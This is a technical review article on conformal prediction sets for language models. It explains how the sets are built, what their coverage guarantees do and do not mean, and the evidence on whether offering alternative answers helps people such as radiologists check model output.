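# Do alternative answers help people check language model output? The evidence on prediction sets

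## What a prediction set is and why a reviewer might want one

A prediction set is a group of candidate answers that a system offers instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the candidates. It uses examples with known answers to set a threshold, so that the sets contain a right answer at a rate the user picks beforehand, such as 90%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed the method in the 1990s for models that predict a label or a number. More recently, researchers have adapted it to large language models, which make mistakes, so people often have to check their output. Even if the sets contain a right answer at the chosen rate, people may not check output better with a set than with a single answer.

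A language model might draft a single X-ray report for a radiologist to review. The report reads well but mentions fluid in the lungs (edema) that the X-ray does not show. Errors like this are hard to catch by reading alone. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognized errors less well as chatbot answers became more fluent and plausible. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied the tone of step-by-step explanations and found that a confident tone lowered the odds that participants noticed a flaw by roughly 40%. Their agreement with the explanations and their stated trust hardly changed, so neither rating showed that they were missing more flaws.

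The same radiologist could instead get three drafts. One wrongly mentions edema, another wrongly mentions congestion near the root of the lungs, and the third has neither error. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a system that keeps sampling drafts until the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable one. Disagreements between the drafts give the radiologist a reason to look at the image again, and one of the drafts is already usable. However, the radiologist has to read three reports, two of which are wrong.

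A prediction set can help in two ways. It supplies alternatives, which matter when the model's top answer is wrong and a lower-ranked one is right. Its size can also indicate the model's uncertainty, if the system shows one answer when the model's confidence is high and several when it is low. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to separate the two effects, because a person could benefit from the alternatives and ignore the size.

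*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) uses a medical example to show what a prediction set adds to more familiar outputs. A basic program names disease B for a patient. A probabilistic program gives disease B a probability of 75%, which is more useful if the probability is accurate. A conformal predictor returns the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, and the doctor can order a test that distinguishes B from D. People use sets in different ways. In an image-labelling study cited in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), some participants formed their own judgment and then checked whether the set included it, while others used the set to narrow the options first. Clinicians in another study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky.

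### How split conformal prediction builds a set

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It takes a finished model as it is and needs no retraining. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure in four steps, which for a question with a fixed list of answers come to this:

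1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits a question. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the answer, so a high score means a low probability.
2. Collect n calibration examples, which are questions with known answers that played no part in training, and compute the score of the true answer to each.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
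4. For a new question, score every possible answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

If X is the new question, Y its true answer and C(X) the set, the procedure guarantees that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the coverage: the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

Suppose nine calibration questions have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. The model gave the true answer a probability of 0.95 on the easiest question and 0.20 on the hardest. With α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.80, and the set keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. A new question whose four options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a set of two answers. A question with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set of one, called a singleton.

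The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new question's true answer, which is still unknown, together with the nine calibration scores. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, ignoring ties. The set misses the true answer only when the new score is the largest of the ten, which happens one time in ten. This holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate.

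The same nine scores produce quite different sets when the user asks for another level of coverage:

| Target coverage | Rank | Threshold | Kept from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | Kept from 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | none | all four | all three |
| 90% | 9 | 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 7 | 0.40 | nothing | 0.90 |

At 95% the rank exceeds the number of scores, so the method has to keep every answer. It needs at least 19 calibration examples to exclude any answer at that target. At 70% the first set is empty because no option reaches the required probability of 0.60. An empty set is of little use to a reviewer, and Angelopoulos and Bates modify one of their procedures to prevent it.

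The guarantee holds for any score, so it is not evidence that the sets are useful. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a score that is pure noise, which produces random sets of labels just large enough to reach the target coverage. A better model or a better score gives smaller sets at the same coverage, with sizes that follow the difficulty of the question. Even sensible scores involve trade-offs. Using one minus the probability of the answer as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but coverage tends to be below the target on hard groups of cases and above it on easy ones. An alternative score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one, which reduces that imbalance.

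### Sets of a fixed size

A simpler way to offer alternatives is a top-k set, which always holds the model's k highest-ranked answers, whatever their probabilities. In the worked example, a top-2 set matches the conformal set on the first question. On the second, it adds an answer with a probability of 0.06, and the reviewer can no longer tell that one answer was much more probable than the others. Cresswell and colleagues write that top-k sets provide alternatives but "do not quantify uncertainty". A user also cannot choose the error rate in advance, but can only pick k and then measure how often the sets leave out the correct answer.

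The three tasks in their study show how much size the conformal method can save. In each case the top-k set had three labels.

| Task | Top answer right | Coverage of top-3 sets | Coverage of conformal sets | Average size of conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of named entity in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

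The difference between the first two columns of percentages is the gain from including alternatives. On the Reddit comments, the right label came first in only 67.2% of cases but was among the top three in 94.4%. The conformal sets kept most of that gain with fewer labels. The reduction in size was smallest on the Reddit comments, and part of it came from lower coverage, which was 2.6 percentage points below that of the top-3 sets. People in the experiment were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 sets.

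### The limits of the coverage guarantee

Coverage is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which group A makes up 90% of people and group B 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90%, but the sets are worthless to everyone in group B. A user can calibrate separately for groups specified in advance, but this takes more data. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, that coverage can't be guaranteed for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

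The 95% in a 95% prediction set describes how the procedure performs over many cases and many draws of calibration data. In a single case, the probability that the set contains the right answer could be much higher or lower. This is easy to misread. Hullman and colleagues point to applied papers that call the sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty, and compare this with the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval. Even Bellotti and Zhao explain their medical example as meaning that the patient has disease B or D with 95% probability.

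Singletons deserve particular attention from a reviewer, since a lone answer probably gets the least scrutiny. Overall coverage of 90% is compatible with lower coverage among singletons and higher coverage among large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately by set size for this kind of reason, and anyone who plans to accept singletons without checking them would need the coverage for singletons rather than the overall figure.

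Coverage also depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent examples without tied scores, the long-run coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With nine examples and α = 0.1, this is Beta(9, 1). Its mean is 90%, as the guarantee requires, but there is a 13% chance (0.8 to the ninth power) that coverage will be below 80%. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of that size as a rough guideline.

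The coverage guarantee also does not identify the right answer. Hullman and colleagues stress that a set alone does not show which of its members are more credible, whereas a decision maker can act directly on a calibrated probability. In the worked example, the two answers in the set had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, but a reviewer who sees only the set does not learn this. Reviewers must choose from the set using their own knowledge, and coverage guarantees nothing about how well they choose.

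All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. The calibration data must resemble the new cases, though the model's training data need not. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a lender that builds a credit model on past cardholders, who are mostly older and male, and then applies it to applicants who are younger and more often women. Conditions can also change over time. If a team calibrates on last year's questions and its users start asking different ones, the team can no longer rely on the formula to predict how often the sets will contain a right answer.

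### From a list of labels to generated text

The procedure also requires the system to score every possible answer. This is simple when the answers come from a fixed list, as in the tasks of Cresswell and colleagues, which had 20, 10 and 10 labels, with exactly one counted as right. An X-ray report has no such list. Campos and colleagues name two obstacles: the number of possible texts is astronomically large, and successive words are not exchangeable, because a language model writes each word based on the words before it. Most research therefore treats a whole answer as the unit. The system samples a limited number of answers and selects among them.

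Deciding which answers are correct is also harder. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that a correct answer can take many equivalent forms, which makes it intractable to define a score over all valid outputs. Sometimes the correct answers differ in substance. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, gives the example "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government.

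Researchers deal with this by defining an admissible answer, one that passes a stated test of acceptability. Quach and colleagues use what they call an admission function. For the X-ray reports, it extracts the individual findings from a draft and checks whether they correspond to those of an expert radiologist. The guarantee then becomes

P(at least one answer in C(X) is admissible) ≥ 1 − α.

A prediction set's usefulness depends on the test that decides whether an answer is acceptable. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* warns that such tests may let through incomplete or misleading responses, so a set can count as a success even if it contains no answer a careful reviewer would approve. A test that compares answers with a single reference may also reject correct ones. For example, if the question asks for a capital of South Africa and the reference answer is Pretoria, the test may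 reject Cape Town, which is also a capital.

Sampling also limits the coverage a system can reach with text answers. A system choosing from a fixed list of labels can always reach the target by keeping more of the list, but when every sampled text answer is wrong, no threshold helps. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call the resulting limit the minimum achievable risk level. *MiRD* (2026) divides the risk of a miss into two parts: the chance that sampling produces no admissible answer, and the chance that selection discards every admissible answer that was sampled. Azizi points out that a target of 90% is unattainable if a model's samples include the reference answer for only 40% of questions, and measured a mean coverage of 0.65 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. The models were fairly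 small, at 4 to 32 billion parameters. A stronger model should include a right answer more often, but its coverage is still limited by the share of questions for which it samples one.

Set size is also harder to interpret for generated answers than for labels. When only one label is right, every additional label in the set is a mistake that the reviewer has to reject, and a larger set means more doubt. Three generated answers may all be admissible, or they may be three wordings of the same error. Quach and colleagues discard drafts that are too similar to earlier ones, and Azizi groups answers by meaning before counting them. Without a step like this, the number of candidates is a poor guide to the model's uncertainty.

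## Theory: when more than one answer should improve a decision

A person with a prediction set can get the right answer by picking it from the set or, when the set has missed it, by finding it some other way. Let c be the coverage, a the chance that the person picks the right answer when the set contains it, and b the chance that the person finds the right answer when the set does not. Then

accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

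Under restricted choice, the person must answer from the set, so b is zero and accuracy is c·a. Under free choice, the person may also answer from outside the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a restricted-choice system for experts who sort cases into known categories. The paper points out that coverage determines how often such a system misleads the expert, while the size of the set determines how hard the remaining choice is.

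Higher coverage can therefore lower accuracy. Suppose small sets have 94% coverage and people pick the right label in 90% of the covered cases. Under restricted choice, their accuracy is 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6%. Raising coverage to 99% requires larger sets, and if people then pick correctly in only 82% of covered cases, accuracy falls to 0.99 × 0.82 ≈ 81.2%. To match their accuracy with the smaller sets, they would have to pick correctly in about 85.5% of covered cases.

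If people may choose answers outside the set, and find the right one half the time when the set omits it, accuracy rises to 0.876 with the small sets but only to 0.817 with the large ones, which rarely omit it. This assumes that a stays the same. It may fall, because people will sometimes choose outside the set when the right answer is in it. Straitouri and colleagues restrict the choice to the set because good results would otherwise depend on the expert's sense of when to ignore it.

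When people must choose from the set they are shown, a set with one answer makes them exactly as accurate as the model, and a set with every answer leaves them as accurate as they would be alone. A set of intermediate size is worth showing only if it makes them more accurate than both the model and themselves alone. Straitouri and colleagues therefore choose the coverage level that maximizes the expert's estimated accuracy instead of fixing it at 90% or 95%. With m calibration examples there are only m different thresholds to compare, so the search is easy.

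Estimating *a* is harder. Their method starts from the mistakes that experts make with the full list and assumes that, when the system removes some labels, the expert's choices spread over the remaining ones in the same proportions. Take an expert who looks at photographs of wolves and answers "wolf" 60% of the time, "husky" 25%, "fox" 10% and "bear" 5%. This expert should pick correctly about 71% of the time (60/85) from the set {wolf, husky} and 92% of the time (60/65) from {wolf, bear}. The second set helps more because it removes "husky", the expert's most common mistake. In simulations that combined this model with real expert predictions, simulated experts using the sets made over 72% fewer errors than the classifier alone. However, no one chose from a set in those simulations, and the model assumes that removing a wrong label never makes a person less accurate.

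### The threshold for generated answers

The same arithmetic applies to generated text, with "right" replaced by "admissible". Suppose a language model's single answer is admissible 70% of the time and a set of its answers contains an admissible one 90% of the time. A reviewer who always accepts the single answer has an accuracy of 70%. If the reviewer must instead choose from the set, and picks an admissible answer in a fraction a of the cases where the set contains one, accuracy is 0.9 × a. The set helps this reviewer only if a is above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

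Suppose the set also includes the original answer. Out of 100 questions, the original is right on 70, only an alternative is right on 20, and nothing in the set is right on 10. A reviewer who finds the right alternative on half of the 20 gains ten correct answers. That gain disappears if the reviewer also switches from a correct original to a wrong alternative on ten of the 70, or one in seven.

More careful reviewers have a higher threshold. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong single answers and never rejects a right one. This reviewer is 79% accurate without the set. If they also correct 30% of the cases where the whole set is wrong, the set helps only if they pick correctly in more than 84% of covered cases.

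Picking correctly may be easier with generated answers than with labels, because more than one generated answer can be admissible. If two of three candidates are admissible, a random pick succeeds two times in three. But the coverage guarantee covers only whether the set contains at least one admissible answer, not what share of its answers are admissible, so two systems with 90% coverage could give a reviewer very different chances of picking correctly.

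### When the person and the model make different mistakes

Whether the gains outnumber the losses depends partly on how the person's errors relate to the model's. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study an algorithm that ranks n items and shows its top k to a person, who must pick one of them. Both have an imperfect ranking of the items. In their main model, known as the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order:

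P(ranking) ∝ exp(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order).

A higher φ means a more accurate ranker. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the person and the algorithm have the same φ and err independently, a person choosing between the algorithm's top two items is more likely to pick the best one than either would be alone. Their proof matches each pair of rankings in which the person corrects the algorithm's wrong top pick with a pair in which the person rejects a right one. There are equally many of each, but the corrections are more probable when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and err independently.

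The benefit can be small, and it disappears quickly when the assumptions change. The table applies their formulas to a case where the model shows two of three items. The person's φ is 1 in every row, and the model's is 1 in the first and third rows and 2 in the second.

| Case | Model alone | Person alone | Coverage (c) | Correct pick when covered (a) | Person with set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
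| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 66.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| More accurate model, independent errors | 86.7% | 66.5% | 98.4% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| Equal accuracy, person follows the model's ranking | 66.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 60.7% | 55.2% |

In the second row, the set makes the person more accurate, but still much less accurate than the model's top answer. Donahue and colleagues find that the person's accuracy matters more than the model's. A good model already includes the best item almost every time, so improving it adds little, whereas a more accurate person chooses better from every set. With three items, a person with a φ of 1 can gain from an algorithm whose φ is as low as 0.77. When the algorithm is more accurate than the person, the range in which both benefit is very narrow. A reviewer who is less accurate than the language model may therefore do better by accepting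 the top answer than by choosing between two.

The third row shows the effect of anchoring, where the person starts from the algorithm's ranking. At full anchoring, people ignore what they know and reproduce that ranking with additional errors. Donahue and colleagues prove that this is always worse than using the algorithm alone, however many items the algorithm shows and however accurate it or the person is. In their simulations of partial anchoring with five items, sets still helped if the anchoring was weak or the set was small. Errors can also coincide because the person and the algorithm rely on the same information.

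Anchoring is a reason to consider showing candidates in random order, but doing so may remove the only indication of which candidate the model gave the highest probability.

### Narrowing a list and adding to it

In all these models, the person chooses from a predefined list, and the set shortens it. Straitouri and colleagues justify their design with research finding that people tend to narrow their options to a few before making a final decision. Their system does this narrowing for the expert, and it helps by removing wrong labels the expert might otherwise have chosen. If it removes the right label, an expert who knows the whole list can at least notice that something is missing.

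A reviewer of generated text usually has no such list. They have the X-ray or the question, and perhaps an answer of their own. A set of generated answers can include a possibility they hadn't considered, so they may succeed on cases where they would have failed alone. It can also introduce an error that would never have occurred to them, and fluent, confident prose may make that error tempting. A set of labels can't introduce new errors in this way, because every label was already on the expert's list.

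Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, describe a way to build sets that add to a person's own ideas. The person first proposes a set of plausible answers, H, and the system returns a revised set, C. If Y is the true answer, the system has to meet two conditions:

P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε

P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ.

One requirement limits how often the system drops a right answer that the person proposed. A second sets a minimum for how often the system must supply the right answer when the person left it out. The smallest prediction sets that meet both requirements use two thresholds on the model's score, one for answers the person proposed and another for all others.

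For example, suppose that people's own proposals include the right answer 80% of the time. The system may drop it in at most 5% of those cases and must supply it in at least 60% of the others. The revised sets have coverage of at least 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%. At these limits, the system adds 12 percentage points of coverage by supplying answers people had missed and loses four by dropping answers they had proposed. A system that kept every right answer people had proposed but supplied only 40% of those they had missed would also have 88% coverage, so overall coverage can't distinguish the two systems.

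The person still has to recognize the new answer as right, and neither condition guarantees that. With open-ended text, the system is also limited to answers it has sampled.

The contrast between labels and text is weaker when there are many labels. Hullman and colleagues discuss an image-labelling task with about 1,000 labels, too many for anyone to consider each time. A set can remind people of labels they would have overlooked. The researchers also suggest that seeing several answers may encourage people to think more broadly about what could be true, including possibilities outside the set, but they say current theory can't measure this possible benefit.

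### What a person should do with a set

The value of a prediction set depends on how the person uses it, and most decisions have no single best way to use one. Hullman and colleagues show this by comparing sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often events occur. If a calibrated model gives melanoma a probability of 30%, and the doctor knows nothing beyond what the model knows, the doctor should treat the 30% as correct, weigh how harmful each possible error would be, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The doctor can't do this calculation with a set that contains melanoma and psoriasis, because the set gives no probability for either.

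They describe several strategies people might follow instead. Suppose someone judges from experience that the probabilities are one half for condition A, one third for B and one sixth for C, and the system returns {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%.

| Strategy | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the set to check prior beliefs | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treat everything in the set as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |
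| Prepare for the worst case in the set | none needed | none needed | none needed |

The person in the first row assigns 95% probability to the set as a whole and divides it between B and C in proportion to how likely they thought each was before seeing the set. This misapplies the coverage rate to a single case and treats the possible sets as if they never overlapped. The person in the second row forgets that the set can be wrong. The person in the third row ignores probability and compares only the outcomes that the set leaves open. People using different strategies could reasonably choose different treatments after seeing the same set.

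Other strategies are less precise. A person with little time might start from the set and focus on telling its answers apart. In image-labelling research, the set seemed to prompt some participants to consider similar labels outside it, such as another breed of dog when the set included one.

In principle, someone with a long record of past sets and outcomes could work out how often each answer was right when a given set appeared, and then choose optimally. But they would be ignoring the case in front of them, and so not using their expertise. At the other extreme, a person who fully understands how the features of a case relate to its outcome gains nothing from a set. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a set can be useful only to people whose knowledge is incomplete, and that its value depends on exactly what they know. For a reviewer of generated text, its value depends partly on how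 well they can judge each candidate against the source.

Calibrated probabilities also have problems. A doctor who has talked to the patient knows things that aren't in the medical record, so a probability that is accurate given the record may be wrong given everything the doctor knows. The amount of data needed to calibrate the probabilities of many labels at once grows exponentially with the number of labels. People also don't always use probabilities well. Hullman and colleagues expect that people who tend to treat a high probability as certainty would vary their decisions more if they saw a set. For example, someone who reads "90% B" as "B" might consider D when the system shows {B, D}.

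### The case for sets in risk-averse decisions

The accuracy formula counts every error equally, but missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) that prediction sets are the right format for people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes. Such a person looks for the action with the highest utility they can count on with probability at least 1 − α, rather than the one with the best average result. In finance, this level of utility is called the value at risk.

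For this person, the best rule is to find the worst outcome that each action could have within the set and take the action whose worst outcome is best:

choose the action that maximizes min u(action, y) over all y in C(X),

where u is the utility of an action when the true answer is y. Take the patient from Bellotti and Zhao's example, whose set was {B, D}, and suppose that the doctor has three treatments available. The utilities here are invented for illustration.

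| Treatment | Utility if B | Utility if D | Worst case | Average if B is 75% likely and D 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Drug for D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Broader drug | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A risk-averse doctor needs only the prediction set to choose the broader drug, whereas a doctor who maximizes the average outcome needs the probabilities to choose the drug for B.

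Kiyani and colleagues prove that if α is below 0.5 and the set is all that the person knows, no rule has a better guarantee than this worst-case rule across all the data distributions compatible with the stated coverage. They also prove that a risk-averse person who knew the full distribution of the data could do no better than to apply the same rule to the best sets for the decision.

The second result does not cover the standard sets of the previous section, which ignore the consequences of a mistake. The optimal sets depend on the utility function, so the system's designers must know, in numbers, how good or bad each action would be in each case. Kiyani and colleagues also show that these sets needn't come from thresholding a score. Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over cases.

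For reviewing text, the greater difficulty is that a reviewer often has no equivalent of the broader drug. If the task is to pick the one right answer, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, every choice from a set of two or more has a worst case of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. The rule becomes useful if the reviewer has a safer option, such as passing the case to a specialist. If referral has a utility of 0.3, the rule is to accept an answer when the set contains only one and refer every other case, even when the right candidate is obvious to the reviewer. The theorem assumes that the person has no information beyond the set, but organizations employ reviewers because they do have more. The theorem is a good argument for using sets to decide when to be cautious, but a weaker argument for having reviewers choose answers from them.

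### Do more options overwhelm people?

The number of options might also affect people in ways that none of these models include. Under the choice overload hypothesis, large selections leave people less satisfied or less willing to choose. In the best-known experiment, shoppers passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who saw 6 jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

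The effect has turned out to be unreliable. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive values mean overload. Results varied more between experiments than chance would explain, with large effects in both directions. Published articles were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished work, so the true average may be even lower. An attempt to repeat the jam experiment in a German supermarket found no harm from the larger selection.

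Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) reached a different conclusion in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. Across 99 observations covering 7,202 people, they found a significant overall effect once they accounted for four conditions. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to make as little effort as possible. Zhang and Xu note that findings in this field appear inconsistent even among meta-analyses.

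Neither result transfers easily to prediction sets. The experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues analysed compared an average of seven options with an average of 34, while a reviewer is more likely to compare one answer with two or three. Most participants were choosing things like chocolates, pens or wine, so there was no correct answer. The researchers measured satisfaction, the amount people consumed or whether they chose anything. These outcomes don't measure accuracy, since a reviewer could dislike a set and still find the right answer in it.

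The conditions under which overload appeared are more informative than the averages. People with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options, which suggests that an experienced reviewer may cope well with several drafts. In individual experiments, larger selections reduced satisfaction only when people were short of time, or only when each option had many attributes to compare. In another experiment, larger selections made people less likely to choose when they expected to have to justify their choice. Three radiology reports are a small selection by the standards of this research, but each contains many findings to compare. The radiologist may also have little time, and must be able to defend the report that goes into the patient's record.

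## Benchmark tests: building reliable sets of generated answers

A set of generated answers is useful to a reviewer only if it usually contains an admissible answer and is short enough to read. Researchers have worked on both requirements using benchmarks, where software checks the answers and nobody has to choose between them. The starting point is conformal language modeling, which Quach and colleagues introduced in 2023. Later methods have the same goal but sample, filter or calibrate differently.

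### Sampling until the set is good enough

A system can't score every possible text, so conformal language modeling builds a set one answer at a time:

1. The language model writes an answer.
2. The system rejects the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, the answer joins the set.
3. The system computes a confidence score for the whole set. It stops if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise goes back to step 1.

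In the experiments, the system also stopped after 20 samples. It estimated each answer's quality from the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. It measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Quach and colleagues tried several confidence scores for the set, including the number of samples, the quality of the best answer and the sum of all the answers' qualities.

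The thresholds need calibration because the chance that a sample is admissible is unknown and varies from question to question. If every sample had the same known chance, independently of the others, a system could stop after a fixed number of samples. With a 40% chance, for example, five samples would all be inadmissible only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time, so stopping at five would give coverage above 90%.

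The three thresholds, for quality, similarity and set confidence, affect one another. For example, a strict quality filter may discard the only admissible answer sampled so far, and the system may then need more samples to find another. Ordinary conformal calibration sets a single threshold, so Quach and colleagues use a framework called Learn Then Test. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the resulting sets miss more often than the user will tolerate. With 100 calibration questions and a tolerated miss rate of 30%, a combination passes a test at the 5% level only if its sets miss on 22 questions or fewer.

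If the system tested many combinations this way, a bad one might pass by luck. It therefore uses part of the calibration data to rank the promising combinations, then tests them in order on the remaining data and stops at the first failure. From those that pass, it picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

The guarantee has two error rates, ε and δ:

P( P(at least one answer in C(X) is admissible | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

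The inner probability is over new questions, and the outer one is over draws of the calibration data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible calibration sets lead to thresholds with coverage of 90% or more. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only the average coverage over new questions and calibration sets, whereas here the user can choose δ to limit how often a calibration set leads to lower coverage.

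### Marking the reliable parts of a long answer

A draft X-ray report can be wrong as a whole and still contain correct sentences. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, which splits every answer in the set into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score and marks those above a further threshold. If α is the tolerated error rate for marking, the guarantee is

P( P(every marked sentence is correct | calibration data) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

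This standard is demanding because even one wrong marked sentence in the set counts as a failure. The system therefore leaves many correct sentences unmarked, so a missing mark doesn't mean a sentence is wrong.

In one example, the system produced three drafts for an X-ray with some scarring in the left lung. It marked sentences that agreed with the radiologist's report, such as one saying the outline of the heart was normal. It did not mark a sentence in the third draft that wrongly put the scarring in the right lung. For a harder X-ray, it marked nothing in any of the five drafts. A reviewer could use these marks to decide where to look first, but the experiments measured only how many correct sentences the system marked.

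### The first results

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with its own automatic test of admissibility.

| Task | Language model | An answer is admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | GPT-2 small with an image encoder | software assigns it the same 14 medical labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | its ROUGE-L overlap with a human summary is at least 0.35 |
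| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed at or below the target in every task. On trivia questions, confidence scores based on the model's probabilities gave sets that averaged less than half the size of those from counting samples, over the range of targets. On reports and summaries, counting samples gave sets of comparable size, which suggests that the probabilities were less informative about long texts.

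Two examples show why a reviewer shouldn't rely too heavily on these scores. For an article about prostate cancer, the system kept two summaries, and the inadmissible one had the higher score (0.91 against 0.51). For an article about a cycling scandal, the system stopped after two high-scoring summaries, but both left out main points of the reference and were inadmissible. A reader might take such a small set as a sign that the model was sure of its answer.

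### Filtering in sequence

Conformal language modeling needs many labelled answers. Different thresholds keep different answers, so a person or program has to judge up to 20 answers to every calibration question. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) presents SCOPE-Gen, a method that reduces this labelling.

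SCOPE-Gen first samples a batch of answers and then filters it twice. The first filter starts with a random answer and keeps adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. The second takes the answers the first filter kept, in order of estimated quality. A calibrated threshold determines where each stage stops.

The final set contains an admissible answer only if the batch had one and neither filter removed the last of them. The overall coverage is therefore a product:

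coverage = P(the batch has one) × P(one survives filter 1 | the batch has one) × P(one survives filter 2 | one survived filter 1).

If each of the three probabilities is about 96.5%, coverage is about 90%. Each stage has only one threshold, so ordinary conformal prediction can calibrate it on a separate part of the calibration data. Calibration uses only the position of the first admissible answer in the sequence, so checking can stop once that answer is found.

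Kladny and colleagues compared the two methods at a target coverage of 70%, with 600 calibration examples and 300 repetitions. Their own method guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets, so they first had to express the other method's guarantee, which uses ε and δ, as an average too. They show that it implies average coverage of at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ), which is 85.5% when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

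| Task | Checks per calibration question, first method | Checks, SCOPE-Gen | Answers per set, first method | Answers per set, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

SCOPE-Gen roughly halved the size of the sets for the two long-text tasks and needed about a fifth as many checks. Limiting the first method to ten samples per question also reduced the number of checks, but the method then failed to find valid thresholds for X-ray reports in 82% of repetitions.

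Even with the better method, a radiologist would have had to read seven drafts on average, and three sets in ten could still have lacked an admissible one. Calibration also failed in 20% of the X-ray repetitions. Much of this is due to the language model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Sets from a current model would probably be much smaller, because it should produce an admissible answer in fewer attempts.

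### Predicting how many samples a question needs

Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, decide how many answers to sample before the model writes any. Their method, Generative Prediction Sets, records how many samples the model needed to reach its first admissible answer on each calibration question. The task is then to predict that number for a new question, and predicting numbers is a standard use of conformal prediction.

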